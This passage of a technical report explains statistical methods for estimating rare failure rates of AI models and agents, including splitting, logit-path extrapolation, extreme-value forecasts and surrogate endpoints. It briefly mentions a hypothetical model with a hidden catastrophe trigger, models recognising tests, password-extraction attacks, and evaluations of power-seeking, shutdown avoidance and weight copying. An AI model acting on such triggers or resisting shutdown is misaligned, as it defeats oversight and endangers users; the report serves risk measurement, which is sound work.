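Repeating the procedure does not always reveal the problem. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* describes a simulated particle that can cross between two valleys through either of two channels. The estimate is correct on average for any severity score, but with too few runs, different scores gave confidence intervals that did not overlap. In the hardest case, some intervals still did not overlap after six million runs.

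An intervention can create the same problem by closing only one of the routes. Suppose the company's old agent causes 100 permanent losses in a million tasks. It empties the wrong folder 20,000 times, but a backup usually survives, so only 20 of these incidents cause permanent loss. It also runs an outdated script 160 times, and half the time the script destroys the backups as well. The company then adds a confirmation step that prevents 95% of the wrong-folder incidents but does not affect the script.

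| Per million tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-folder incidents | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Script incidents | 160 | 160 |
| All incidents | 20,160 | 1,160 |
| Permanent losses | 100 | 81 |
| Share of incidents that end in permanent loss | 0.5% | 7% |

Incidents fall by 94%, but permanent losses fall by only 19%. If the company assumes that 0.5% of incidents still end in permanent loss, it will expect about 6 losses when it should expect 81. The confirmation step has removed mostly harmless incidents, so the remaining ones are, on average, about 14 times as likely to end in permanent loss.

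Running subset simulation separately on each version avoids this assumption but can produce a different error. If the company keeps 100 random incidents from the old agent as seeds, there is a 45% chance that none of them involves the script. In that case, if small changes to a wrong-folder incident never lead to the script, the estimate for the old agent will be about 20 losses per million. For the new agent, the seeds will almost certainly include the script, and the estimate will be about 81 per million. The company would conclude that the confirmation step had quadrupled the failure rate, when the step had reduced it.

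Researchers have changed the algorithm so that it drops fewer routes. Kinnear and DiazDelaO divide the samples into regions and continue the search in each. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, keep samples from several directions at every stage. Both changes help only if the early samples contain some trace of each route. A developer who knows about a dangerous route, for example from an incident report, can estimate its probability separately and add it to the others.

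No version of splitting helps estimate the probability of a failure that gives no warning. For example, the Alignment Research Center imagines a system that waits for the solution to a puzzle before causing a catastrophe. This system would produce no near misses to count, and its severity score would stay at zero until the catastrophe unless the scoring method could detect the hidden trigger inside the model.

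## Can a failure rate be extrapolated from a less safe version of the model?

Engineers often test products under harsher conditions than normal use, then extrapolate the results to normal use. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, half the bearings fail within about ten months. AI developers can do something similar by measuring how often a failure occurs in less safe versions of a model, where it is common, and extending the trend to the safe version.

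Developers usually already have a less safe version, such as the model before safety training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards against harmful answers, which the company uses in tests where refusals would interfere.

### A path between two models

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, that determines the token's probability. If two versions of a model share a vocabulary, a program can mix their logits at each step and sample from the mixture. Let λ be the position on a path from the safer version (λ = 0) to the less safe one (λ = 1). Then

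logits(λ) = (1 − λ) × safer logits + λ × less safe logits.

If λ is above 1, the mixture exaggerates the difference between the two versions and usually fails more often than the less safe one.

Suppose an agent has only two options at some step, deleting a folder or leaving it alone. The odds of deletion are 1 to 10,000 in the safer version and even in the less safe one. Mixing the logits averages the logarithms of the odds, so the odds are 1 to 1,000 a quarter of the way from the safer version to the less safe one, and 1 to 100 halfway. For a single choice between two tokens, the log-odds follow an exact straight line. A full answer involves many choices, and its failure rate is not guaranteed to do the same.

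*Logit path extrapolation*, which two researchers proposed in May 2026, relies on the logarithm of the failure rate often being close to a straight line. In their experiment, this held wherever the rate was below about 50%. They used the small open model Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy that lacks the internal direction responsible for refusals, and applied the method to each of 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench test suite.

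1. Start near the safer model and move towards the abliterated one in steps of 0.05, with ten rollouts at each position, until at least half the answers are harmful.
2. Move back towards the safer model with up to 100 rollouts at each position, and stop when a position produces no harmful answers.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates and read off its value at λ = 0.

The researchers tested logit path extrapolation on requests that Qwen had refused 100 times out of 100. They measured how well it separated requests that Qwen would answer at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those it never answered. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen request of the first kind gets a higher estimate than one of the second kind. Logit path extrapolation matched direct sampling's score while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts. It also beat importance sampling from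 the abliterated model, but the researchers did not compare it with the carefully tuned proposals that Angell and colleagues used.

This score depends only on the ranking of the requests, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same score. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the riskiest requests and may not apply to measuring their failure rates.

Extrapolation also magnifies sampling errors. Suppose the company's coding agent deletes data in 10% of rollouts at λ = 0.75 and 1% at λ = 0.5. Extending the line to λ = 0 gives a rate of 1 in 10,000. In 1,000 rollouts at λ = 0.5, the company would expect ten deletions but could easily see seven. The estimate would then fall to about 1 in 29,000.

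### Measuring the effect of safety training

Sometimes the model rarely fails even before safety training, as in the token-comparison example of Reichherzer and colleagues. Their method, ALE, therefore measures failures at values of λ above 1, where the mixture more than reverses the effect of the training.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* introduced this kind of exaggeration to find unwanted effects of training. In one experiment, a small model trained on data containing 5% bad medical advice gave harmful answers to an unrelated question in 1 of 10,000 rollouts. Exaggerating the effect of the training raised this to 1 in 30. Goodfire warned that the method detects rare behaviours but does not measure how common they are. ALE adds a way to estimate the original rates from the exaggerated ones.

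ALE first has to choose where along the path to measure. If λ is too low, there are few failures to count, and if it is too high, nearly every rollout fails and the line flattens out. ALE finds a suitable position with an *unlabelled scan*, which samples rollouts along the path without grading them. In the short coding tests, the scan used 128 rollouts at each of 13 to 23 positions.

At each position, the scan estimates the *KL divergence*, which is the average log ratio of a rollout's probability under the mixture to its probability under the original model. If the mixture differed from the original only in how often it failed, the divergence would depend only on the two failure rates and would level off at −ln q once every rollout failed, where q is the original model's failure rate. In practice, the mixture also changes which failures and which harmless answers appear, so ALE does not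 estimate q from the plateau. It uses the divergence only to find the last stretch where the log of the failure rate seems to rise steadily, and measures at the end of that stretch.

A grader then checks about 1,000 new rollouts from this position. The share of failures gives the failure rate there, and the failures themselves give the slope of the line. To see how, let P(λ) be the failure rate, which is the sum of p_λ(y), the probability of rollout y, over all failing rollouts. Let G(y) be the rate at which ln p_λ(y) changes with λ. The derivative of p_λ(y) is then p_λ(y) × G(y), and dividing the sum of these derivatives by P(λ) gives

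slope of ln P(λ) = Σ [p_λ(y)/P(λ)] × G(y).

The expression in brackets is the probability of rollout y given that the rollout is a failure. The slope is therefore the average of G over the failures, which can be estimated from the sampled failures. For each token in a failure, ALE subtracts the safer model's log-probability from the less safe model's. It then subtracts the average of this difference over all the tokens the mixture could have chosen, and adds up the results to get G. Sampling from the mixture already requires both models' probabilities, so computing G takes no further runs.

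Suppose the company measures its agent at λ = 11, finds deletions in 10.24% of rollouts, and calculates an average G of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Each reduction of λ by 1, towards the safe model, then halves the failure rate. Ten halvings give a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the old agent at λ = 1, and one more gives 1 in 20,000 for the new agent at λ = 0.

This makes the method useful for testing interventions, since one batch of graded rollouts gives the failure rate before and after training. The estimated effect of training is also less sensitive to sampling error than either rate. For example, if the estimated slope is 0.05 too high, the estimated rate for the old agent is about 40% too low, but the estimated effect of training changes only from a factor of 2 to 2.1.

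ALE also calculates a second estimate by multiplying the same failures by their importance weights. This estimate does not require a straight line, but it can count only the kinds of failure in the sample. Reichherzer and colleagues use the second estimate to check the extrapolated one.

### How accurate the estimates were

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates of Qwen3-8B models, the lowest of which was a few in 100,000. The extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases. In a related comparison of 49 rates, direct sampling with 1,024 rollouts per rate would have found no failures for 30 of them. Spreading the same number of graded rollouts over four positions and fitting a line, as in logit path extrapolation, was off by a median factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

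The experiment included only the 41 rates for which direct sampling had found at least five failures, so it provides no evidence of accuracy at much lower rates.

Reichherzer and colleagues published direct counts and ALE estimates for five coding tasks at an earlier and a later stage of safety training. Dividing the earlier rate by the later one for each method, then comparing the two ratios, shows how well ALE measured the effect of the additional training.

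| Source of the security flaw | Earlier failure rate | Later failure rate | Reduction in direct counts | Reduction estimated by ALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-token errors | 1.4% | 0.11% | 13-fold | 11-fold |
| Starting value for encryption | 0.39% | 0.012% | 33-fold | 125-fold |
| Loading of configuration files | 0.43% | 0.010% | 43-fold | 73-fold |
| Encryption key size | 0.72% | 0.009% | 80-fold | 52-fold |
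| Search-pattern input | 2.9% | 0.019% | 150-fold | 92-fold |

ALE correctly showed a large improvement every time, but its estimates of the size of the improvement were off by factors of 1.1 to 3.8. Some of the error may come from the direct counts, one of which includes only five failures. Still, an error of this size would hide a halving of the failure rate, and all five improvements were much larger than that.

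ALE also gives no extrapolated estimate when the slope is zero or negative, so every pair of extrapolated estimates it produces shows that training reduced the failure rate. A developer who suspects that training made a failure more common needs the reweighted estimate or a direct test.

### When the line bends

The slope comes from one position, but the true curve may bend between there and the safe model. In the coding agent example, suppose the slope falls by 0.02 with each step back from λ = 11. The old agent's true failure rate would then be 2.7 times the estimate, and training would have reduced failures by 38% instead of half. Near the safe end, the only way to detect a bend this small is to count the rare failures directly.

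ALE's estimates also depend heavily on how far from the safe model it measures failures. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved the measurement one step further from the safe model, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts. When they moved it two steps closer, 29 of the 31 available estimates were within that range. On one coding task, 698 of 1,024 rollouts failed at the chosen position, and extrapolation would have overestimated the two failure rates by factors of 11 and 71. ALE now gives no extrapolated estimate if more than half the rollouts fail, but the researchers added this rule after seeing direct counts for that task.

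*Why Steering Works* (2026) found a similar pattern when changing a model's activations instead of mixing logits. The log-odds of a behaviour at first rose almost linearly with the strength of the change, but the relationship became strongly nonlinear as the change pushed the activations outside their normal range.

Engineers have long worried about extrapolating too far. Escobar and Meeker cite R. A. Evans, who thought it reasonable to speed up failures tenfold but considered much larger factors mostly imaginary. ALE often extrapolates over a factor of 1,000 or more. The comparison is loose, because Evans was writing about product lifetimes and because Reichherzer and colleagues could check their results against direct counts, which a developer who uses ALE on a rarer failure will not have.

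### When the two models fail in different ways

Escobar and Meeker's first guideline is that an accelerated test must produce the same kind of failure as normal use. In one test of light-emitting diodes, the highest temperature and current caused a new kind of failure. When engineers included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of the diodes' lifetime in normal use.

A less safe model may also fail differently from the safe one. Suppose a safety-trained model calls the user a "numbskull" in 1 of a million answers and a "buffoon" in 10 of a million. Before safety training, it used each word in 10 of a million answers, so training reduced insults by 45%, from 20 to 11 per million. In models extrapolated past the original, away from the safety-trained one, "numbskull" becomes ten times as common with each step, while "buffoon" stays at 10 per million because training did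 not affect it.

At λ = 5, about 10% of answers contain "numbskull". A batch of 1,024 answers will include about 100 of these and almost certainly none with "buffoon". Extrapolation then gives 10 insults per million before training and 1 per million after, an apparent 90% reduction, but the estimate for the trained model is 11 times too low. Reweighting the same answers produces the same mistake, so agreement between ALE's two estimates does not show that either is correct.

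Moving towards a less safe model along any path defined by a safety intervention amplifies the failures that training suppressed, but may barely change the ones it missed. If the logarithm of each kind of failure's rate follows its own straight line, the logarithm of the total rate curves upwards. The fastest-growing kinds dominate the total at the unsafe end and the slowest-growing kinds dominate at the safe end, so a straight line extrapolated from the unsafe end underestimates the safe model's failure rate.

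Reichherzer and colleagues checked what share of the failures they counted directly had also appeared, as the same program, among the amplified failures. For the trained model in the task on starting values for encryption, none had. The reweighted estimate was 77 times too low, but the extrapolated one was 31% too high. In one version of the configuration-file task, 12% had appeared, and the reweighted estimate was 24 times too low and the extrapolated one about 8 times too low. When at least 90% had appeared, a reweighted estimate was always the closest, and extrapolation was once five times too high. A developer can't use this overlap to choose between the estimates, because calculating it requires the direct counts.

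*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that interpolating between two models by mixing their logits cannot make a response likely if both models make it very unlikely, provided the models do not differ too much. The developer therefore needs a less safe model that often fails in the same ways as the safe one.

Moving along the path can also change behaviour other than the failure. When Anthropic exaggerated the differences between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the resulting model more often remarked that it was being tested. If safety training has a similar effect, moving back along the path makes the model both less safe and less likely to recognise a test, so the measured trend combines the two changes.

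### Which developers and interventions the method suits

Both methods require the full token probabilities of two models with the same vocabulary. A developer has these for its own models, and anyone can calculate them for models with public weights. An outside tester who sees only a commercial model's answers cannot use either method.

If the intervention is a filter or a monitor, the model is the same in both arms, so there is no difference in logits to exaggerate. The company could still build a path to another, less safe model and count a rollout as a failure only if the harmful command gets past the filter. It would then need a separate extrapolation for each arm, and the errors in the two slopes would no longer cancel.

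The evidence so far comes from small models and short outputs. Reichherzer and colleagues limited their simplest tests to 48 tokens, and the longest program in the configuration-file task had 134 tokens. Nobody has yet shown that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line in long agent sessions.

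## Can failures at deployment scale be forecast from a small set of queries?

A developer without a suitable less safe model can extrapolate over the number of queries instead. The more queries a model receives, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues measure how fast this danger increases within a small set of queries and extend the trend to a much larger set.

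The method uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it produces the failure. Two queries that look harmless after one answer can have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion, so these probabilities can show how close the model came to failing even when none of the sampled answers fail.

For example, the company with the coding agent could calculate, for each of 1,000 test tasks, the probability that the agent issues a destructive command. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among the first 100 tasks and 10⁻⁴ among all 1,000. The company wants to know how high it will be among 100,000 tasks.

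### Worst query, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that a fraction 1/n of queries reach or exceed. Q(1,000), for instance, marks the top 0.1% of queries. If p(x) is the elicitation probability of query x, then

P(p(x) ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n.

Jones and colleagues use this quantity to forecast three kinds of risk. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries in deployment. They forecast it with Q(n), the value that one query in n reaches on average. The actual highest value depends on which queries arrive, so even if Q(n) is known exactly, the worst query will exceed it in about 63% of deployments. The probability that all n queries stay below Q(n) is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%.

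The *behaviour frequency* is the fraction of queries that routinely produce the failure, meaning their elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The developer forecasts it by finding the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold and taking 1/n.

The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing n elicitation probabilities at random. They use the measured values for ordinary queries and the extrapolated curve for queries rarer than any in the evaluation set.

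### Why the highest scores should lie on a line

Extending the probabilities themselves soon gives nonsense. In the example, the highest probability rises a hundredfold when the number of tasks rises tenfold. If that continued, it would reach 1 at 100,000 tasks and 100 at a million. Jones and colleagues avoid this by converting each probability into an *elicitation score*,

ψ = −log(−log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so every value on an extrapolated line corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

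The reason to expect a line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. (Road engineers used it to predict crashes from near misses.) Let S(t) be the fraction of queries with a score above t. The highest of n independent scores is at most t only if all n of them are, which has probability

(1 − S(t))^n ≈ exp(−n × S(t)).

Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest score approaches one of three types as n grows. For the *Gumbel* type, the probability that the highest score is at most t is

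exp(−exp(−(t − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location of the distribution and β its spread. The two expressions agree when n × S(t) = exp(−(t − μ)/β). Taking logarithms gives

log S(t) = −t/β + μ/β − log n.

For a given n, this is a straight line in t, which we can write as log S(t) = at + b with a negative slope a. (As n changes, μ changes with it, so b stays the same.) Let ψ(n) be the score that a fraction 1/n of queries exceed. Then −log n = aψ(n) + b, and

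ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore raises the forecast score ψ(n) by the same amount. The developer converts the score back into a probability with Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, but the example has only two points. Raising ψ by a fixed amount divides −log p by a fixed factor. Between 100 and 1,000 tasks, the highest probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so −log p shrinks by a factor of 1.5, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in tasks.

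| Number of tasks | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

According to the same line, about 1 task in 51,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%, and the chance of at least one destructive command in 100,000 tasks is about 12%.

Jones and colleagues assume the tail is of the Gumbel type. With either of the other two types, it would bend away from the line. They support this assumption by analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of a model's average −log p on test text falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. Searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar curve. The analogy makes the line plausible, but only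 experiments can show how well it works.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Most of the experiments counted only one fixed harmful sentence per substance as the failure, because its probability can be calculated from the model without generating any answers.

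Jones and colleagues used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The line's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), and the log-normal forecasts by 2.4 (a factor of about 250). With 1,000 evaluation queries, the line's average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, depending on deployment size. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very far off.

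The line underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, and the log-normal forecast in 72%. Even the exact value of Q(n) would be too low about 63% of the time, so the line tends to overestimate Q(n).

The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, including those from a second set of experiments on misaligned actions.

| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
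| Dangerous substances: worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst query | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

A fixed sentence doesn't represent the range of harmful answers well, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. So in a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When the highest probability was below 50% in the evaluation set but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was correctly above 50% three quarters of the time.

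These results are encouraging, but 100 answers cannot measure a probability much below 1%, so there was less room for large errors than in the main experiments. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries requires 100,000 rollouts. And if the company estimates each probability from a sample, the ten highest estimates will include some that are high by luck, which pushes the forecast up.

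For the misaligned actions, the experiment varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then answered 107 two-choice questions under them. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or shape new ones. The elicitation probability is the probability that the model chooses the misaligned answer.

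The errors in the table combine questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights or other important information elsewhere, so they do not measure how well the method forecasts power-seeking alone. The errors are small partly because the probabilities were often already high. When no prompt in the evaluation set made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the average error for the worst prompt rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

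None of these simulated deployments was more than about a thousand times larger than its evaluation set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they could not check this because they would have had to generate and score that many queries.

### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse why the forecast for the worst query goes wrong. They write the error as

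forecast − actual worst score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term,

plus a remainder that is small for some tails but not for others.

The *rank term* is noise that would exist even if the tail were perfectly straight. The method treats the highest of m scores as the score that one query in m + 1 exceeds. Its true position varies by chance, but on average it is about as extreme as the score that one query in 1.8m exceeds. The method therefore places the highest points too early along the line, which makes the line too steep. For a straight tail and a deployment 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one.

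*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, which presents much the same analysis, describes this overestimate as an error in the safer direction. Schwarzer and Niekum caution against relying on it as a safety margin, because its size depends on the tail and on the sizes of the two sets. A different rule for placing the points can remove the average bias, but random variation remains. In the coding-agent example, the highest probability among 1,000 tasks was about 1 in 10,000, and the forecast for 100,000 tasks was 1.7%. The forecast would have been 6.4% if that highest probability had been about 1 in 3,000, and 0.3% if it had been about 1 in 30,000. A line through ten points is less sensitive to this variation than a line through two, but is still affected by it.

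The *curvature term* depends on the model. A straight-line forecast is too high if the rise in the highest scores slows as the number of queries grows, and too low if it speeds up.

The *occupancy term* appears when deployment includes a rare kind of query that the evaluation set missed. For example, a test of 1,000 tasks would probably miss the unusual folder name that makes one of the earlier agents wipe the database, but a deployment of 100,000 tasks would include about ten such folders. The line then describes only the other tasks, so the forecast can be far too low.

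The forecast also assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any chosen amount in their worst scores, if the deployment is large enough. Attackers who adapt their queries to the model would make the problem worse.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. They used eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters and made each forecast from 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were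 not consistently easier to forecast. But 44 prompts is a very small evaluation set, so its ten highest scores may reflect fairly ordinary prompts more than extreme ones.

Other tests on WildChat gave errors in the opposite direction. The average forecast for the length of the chatbot's replies was too high, possibly because length has a ceiling that the line ignores. The average forecast for a measure of offensive first words was too low with an evaluation set of 1,000 prompts and too high with one of 25,000, although the deployment was ten times larger than the evaluation set in both cases. A developer therefore cannot correct the forecast by always adding the same margin.

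### Training a model to have a predictable tail

If a model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. At each training step, their program randomly splits a large set of tasks into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. It forecasts the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set, then adjusts the model to reduce the squared error between the forecast and actual scores.

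Training this way is dangerous because a model can also become predictable by failing more often. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure on new tasks rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main safeguard is a filter on the training signal that lets each task's score influence the model only when the resulting change would lower that score. The filter can still fail, because all the scores depend on the same model and an update that lowers one can raise another. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore also measured the risk after training.

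They first tried the method on a password game. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, was given a secret password and told never to reveal it, and each prompt was an attempt to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the original model's forecasts with a fitted formula, reduced it less than 6-fold.

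In the other main experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid, and a few layouts contained many traps. The researchers' method reduced the squared error 14-fold, about as much as ordinary training to earn more reward did. When they also corrected each forecast with a fitted formula, the error fell 52-fold with their method and 26-fold with ordinary training.

These are squared errors, so the 60-fold and 14-fold reductions mean the typical error shrank by factors of about eight and four. The password result also has limited practical meaning, because both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and at that level even a poor forecast would hardly matter.

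That probability covers only the first word of a reply, so a model could appear safe and still reveal the password later. To check this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and in 170 of those the password appeared only after the first word. The model trained for forecastability did not leak it in any of its sampled replies.

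In the first training runs on toxic WildChat prompts, the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks, so Schwarzer and Niekum do not count the improved forecasts from those runs as evidence. A gentler version penalises any rise above a task's original score and discourages the model from bunching the high scores together. It reduced the forecasts' squared error 4.4-fold in a harder password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts, and the models still answered ordinary questions normally. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of toxic prompts, but in all 40 sets training made at least one prompt riskier, in the worst case by a factor of about ten.

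The training needs scores for sets as large as the simulated deployment, so it makes most sense for a developer who will later need many forecasts from small sets.

### Forecasts without extrapolation

Angell and colleagues make a more modest forecast that does not assume any shape for the tail. They estimate each query's elicitation probability by importance sampling, which covers any answer that a grader considers harmful, and record what fraction of evaluation queries exceed a threshold τ. If F(τ) is the fraction at or below the threshold, the exposure formula gives the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds it as

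1 − F(τ)^n.

The test used 7,725 queries, made by rewording 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. A random 30% formed the evaluation set, and the other 70% represented deployment. The forecasts agreed well with the results at different thresholds.

This was an easier test than forecasting a large deployment. The second set was only 2.3 times the size of the first, and the random split put different wordings of the same request in both, so few requests in the deployment were really new. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any threshold above the highest value in the evaluation set. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sentences in Jones and colleagues' forecasts with their own estimates, which would measure harm better, but they did not test this.

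### Comparing forecasts before and after an intervention

The company could forecast each coding agent's risk on its worst task and prefer the agent with the lower forecast. But if the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, the company would be unable to tell whether one agent had half the risk of the other. Using the same tasks for both agents should cancel some of the noise, but errors that depend on the shape of the tail may remain.

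Suppose safety training lowers every score ψ by the same amount, enough to turn a probability of 10⁻⁴ into 10⁻⁶. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 tasks then falls from 1.7% to 0.2%. Suppose also that the evaluation set lacked a rare kind of task, so the old forecast was too low and the old agent's true figure was 20%. The new agent's true figure is then 9%. Because training lowered all the scores equally, the forecast is still too low by the same amount on the ψ scale. The company sees the forecast probability fall almost eightfold, while the true probability falls only about twofold.

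The forecasts would be the same if training had lowered the scores on common tasks but not on the rare kind. The worst task would then still have a 20% chance of causing a deletion.

An intervention can also change how fast the risk grows. Suppose the new agent's highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 tasks and about 1 in 30,000 among 1,000. It looks safer than the old agent at both sizes, but its line is steeper, so its forecast for 100,000 tasks is 3.8%, compared with 1.7% for the old agent. The new agent may really be riskier at that scale, or one unusually high score may have distorted the forecast. The company could repeat the comparison on different random subsets of tasks to see how often the new agent's forecast is higher, but this wouldn't account for kinds of tasks missing from the whole set.

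In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose which of two models an automated red-teamer should use to write attacks on a fixed computing budget. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often best. When the two options actually differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. This accuracy may be enough to direct a search for failures, but it would be weak support for releasing one version of an agent instead of another.

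If a filter blocks every destructive command on most tasks, those tasks have an elicitation probability of zero and a ψ of minus infinity, so the company may not have ten usable scores to fit. It could instead forecast the agent's behaviour before filtering, but it would need separate evidence that the filter works on the rare tasks where the agent is most dangerous.

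## What makes a measurement a valid substitute for the real failure?

The methods described so far estimate the rate of the failure itself, or of a simulated version of it. A developer can instead measure a surrogate endpoint and infer from it how the failure rate changed. Medical statisticians have argued since the 1980s about when this inference is justified.

Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014) argue in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* that a treatment's effect on the surrogate has to reliably predict its effect on the real outcome. A strong correlation between the surrogate and the real outcome is not enough. For example, the confirmation step added to the coding agent prevented most incidents but few permanent losses, although every loss began with an incident. Molenberghs and colleagues blame medicine's early failures with surrogates mainly on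 the belief that correlation is enough.

### Prentice's criteria

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) gave the first formal definition of a surrogate. A measurement is a surrogate if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the real outcome. The definition does not cover the size of the effect.

Prentice turned this definition into criteria for the time until a failure. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, restated them for yes-or-no outcomes. Let Z be the arm, S the surrogate, and Y the target endpoint, with Y = 1 if the rollout ends in permanent loss. The failure rate in each arm is a sum over the possible values of S:

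P(Y = 1 | Z) = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z).

The criteria are as follows.

1. P(Y = 1 | S, Z) = P(Y = 1 | S). Among rollouts with the same surrogate value, the risk of failure is the same in both arms.
2. P(Y = 1 | S) ≠ P(Y = 1). The surrogate carries some information about the failure.
3. The treatment's effects on S do not cancel out. For example, it does not prevent one kind of incident and cause another that is just as dangerous.

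If the first criterion holds, Z drops out of the first factor in the sum, so the arms can differ in their failure rates only if they differ in S. The other two criteria ensure that if the arms differ in S, they also differ in their failure rates. The confirmation step violates the first criterion, because the incidents that remained were much more likely to end in permanent loss.

Whether a surrogate meets the criteria depends on the treatment being tested. Prentice's example is smoking, which might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking education but not in a trial of a drug meant to prevent cancer. Similarly, an agent's attempted deletions might work as a surrogate for data loss when testing safety training, but they would be useless for testing a better backup system, which prevents losses without changing what the agent attempts.

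Defining a surrogate that meets the first criterion is also hard. Prentice considers using diagnoses of "advanced" breast cancer to evaluate screening programmes. The definition has to be broad enough that cancers outside it are rarely fatal, but narrow enough that an advanced cancer is equally dangerous in screened and unscreened women. A definition of "attempted deletion" has to meet similar conditions. If it leaves out scripts that delete files indirectly, some losses will occur without a recorded attempt. If it includes every harmless clean-up command, training may remove mostly harmless attempts, leaving the remaining ones more dangerous on average.

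Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that qualify. He pointed to a large trial in which the treated group had lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less, but apparently did not get the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

### The proportion of the effect explained

A statistical test can reject Prentice's first criterion but cannot prove it, since a small trial may simply fail to detect a violation. Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. If β is the treatment effect and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, the *proportion explained* is

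1 − β_S/β.

It equals 1 if the surrogate accounts for the whole effect and 0 if it accounts for none.

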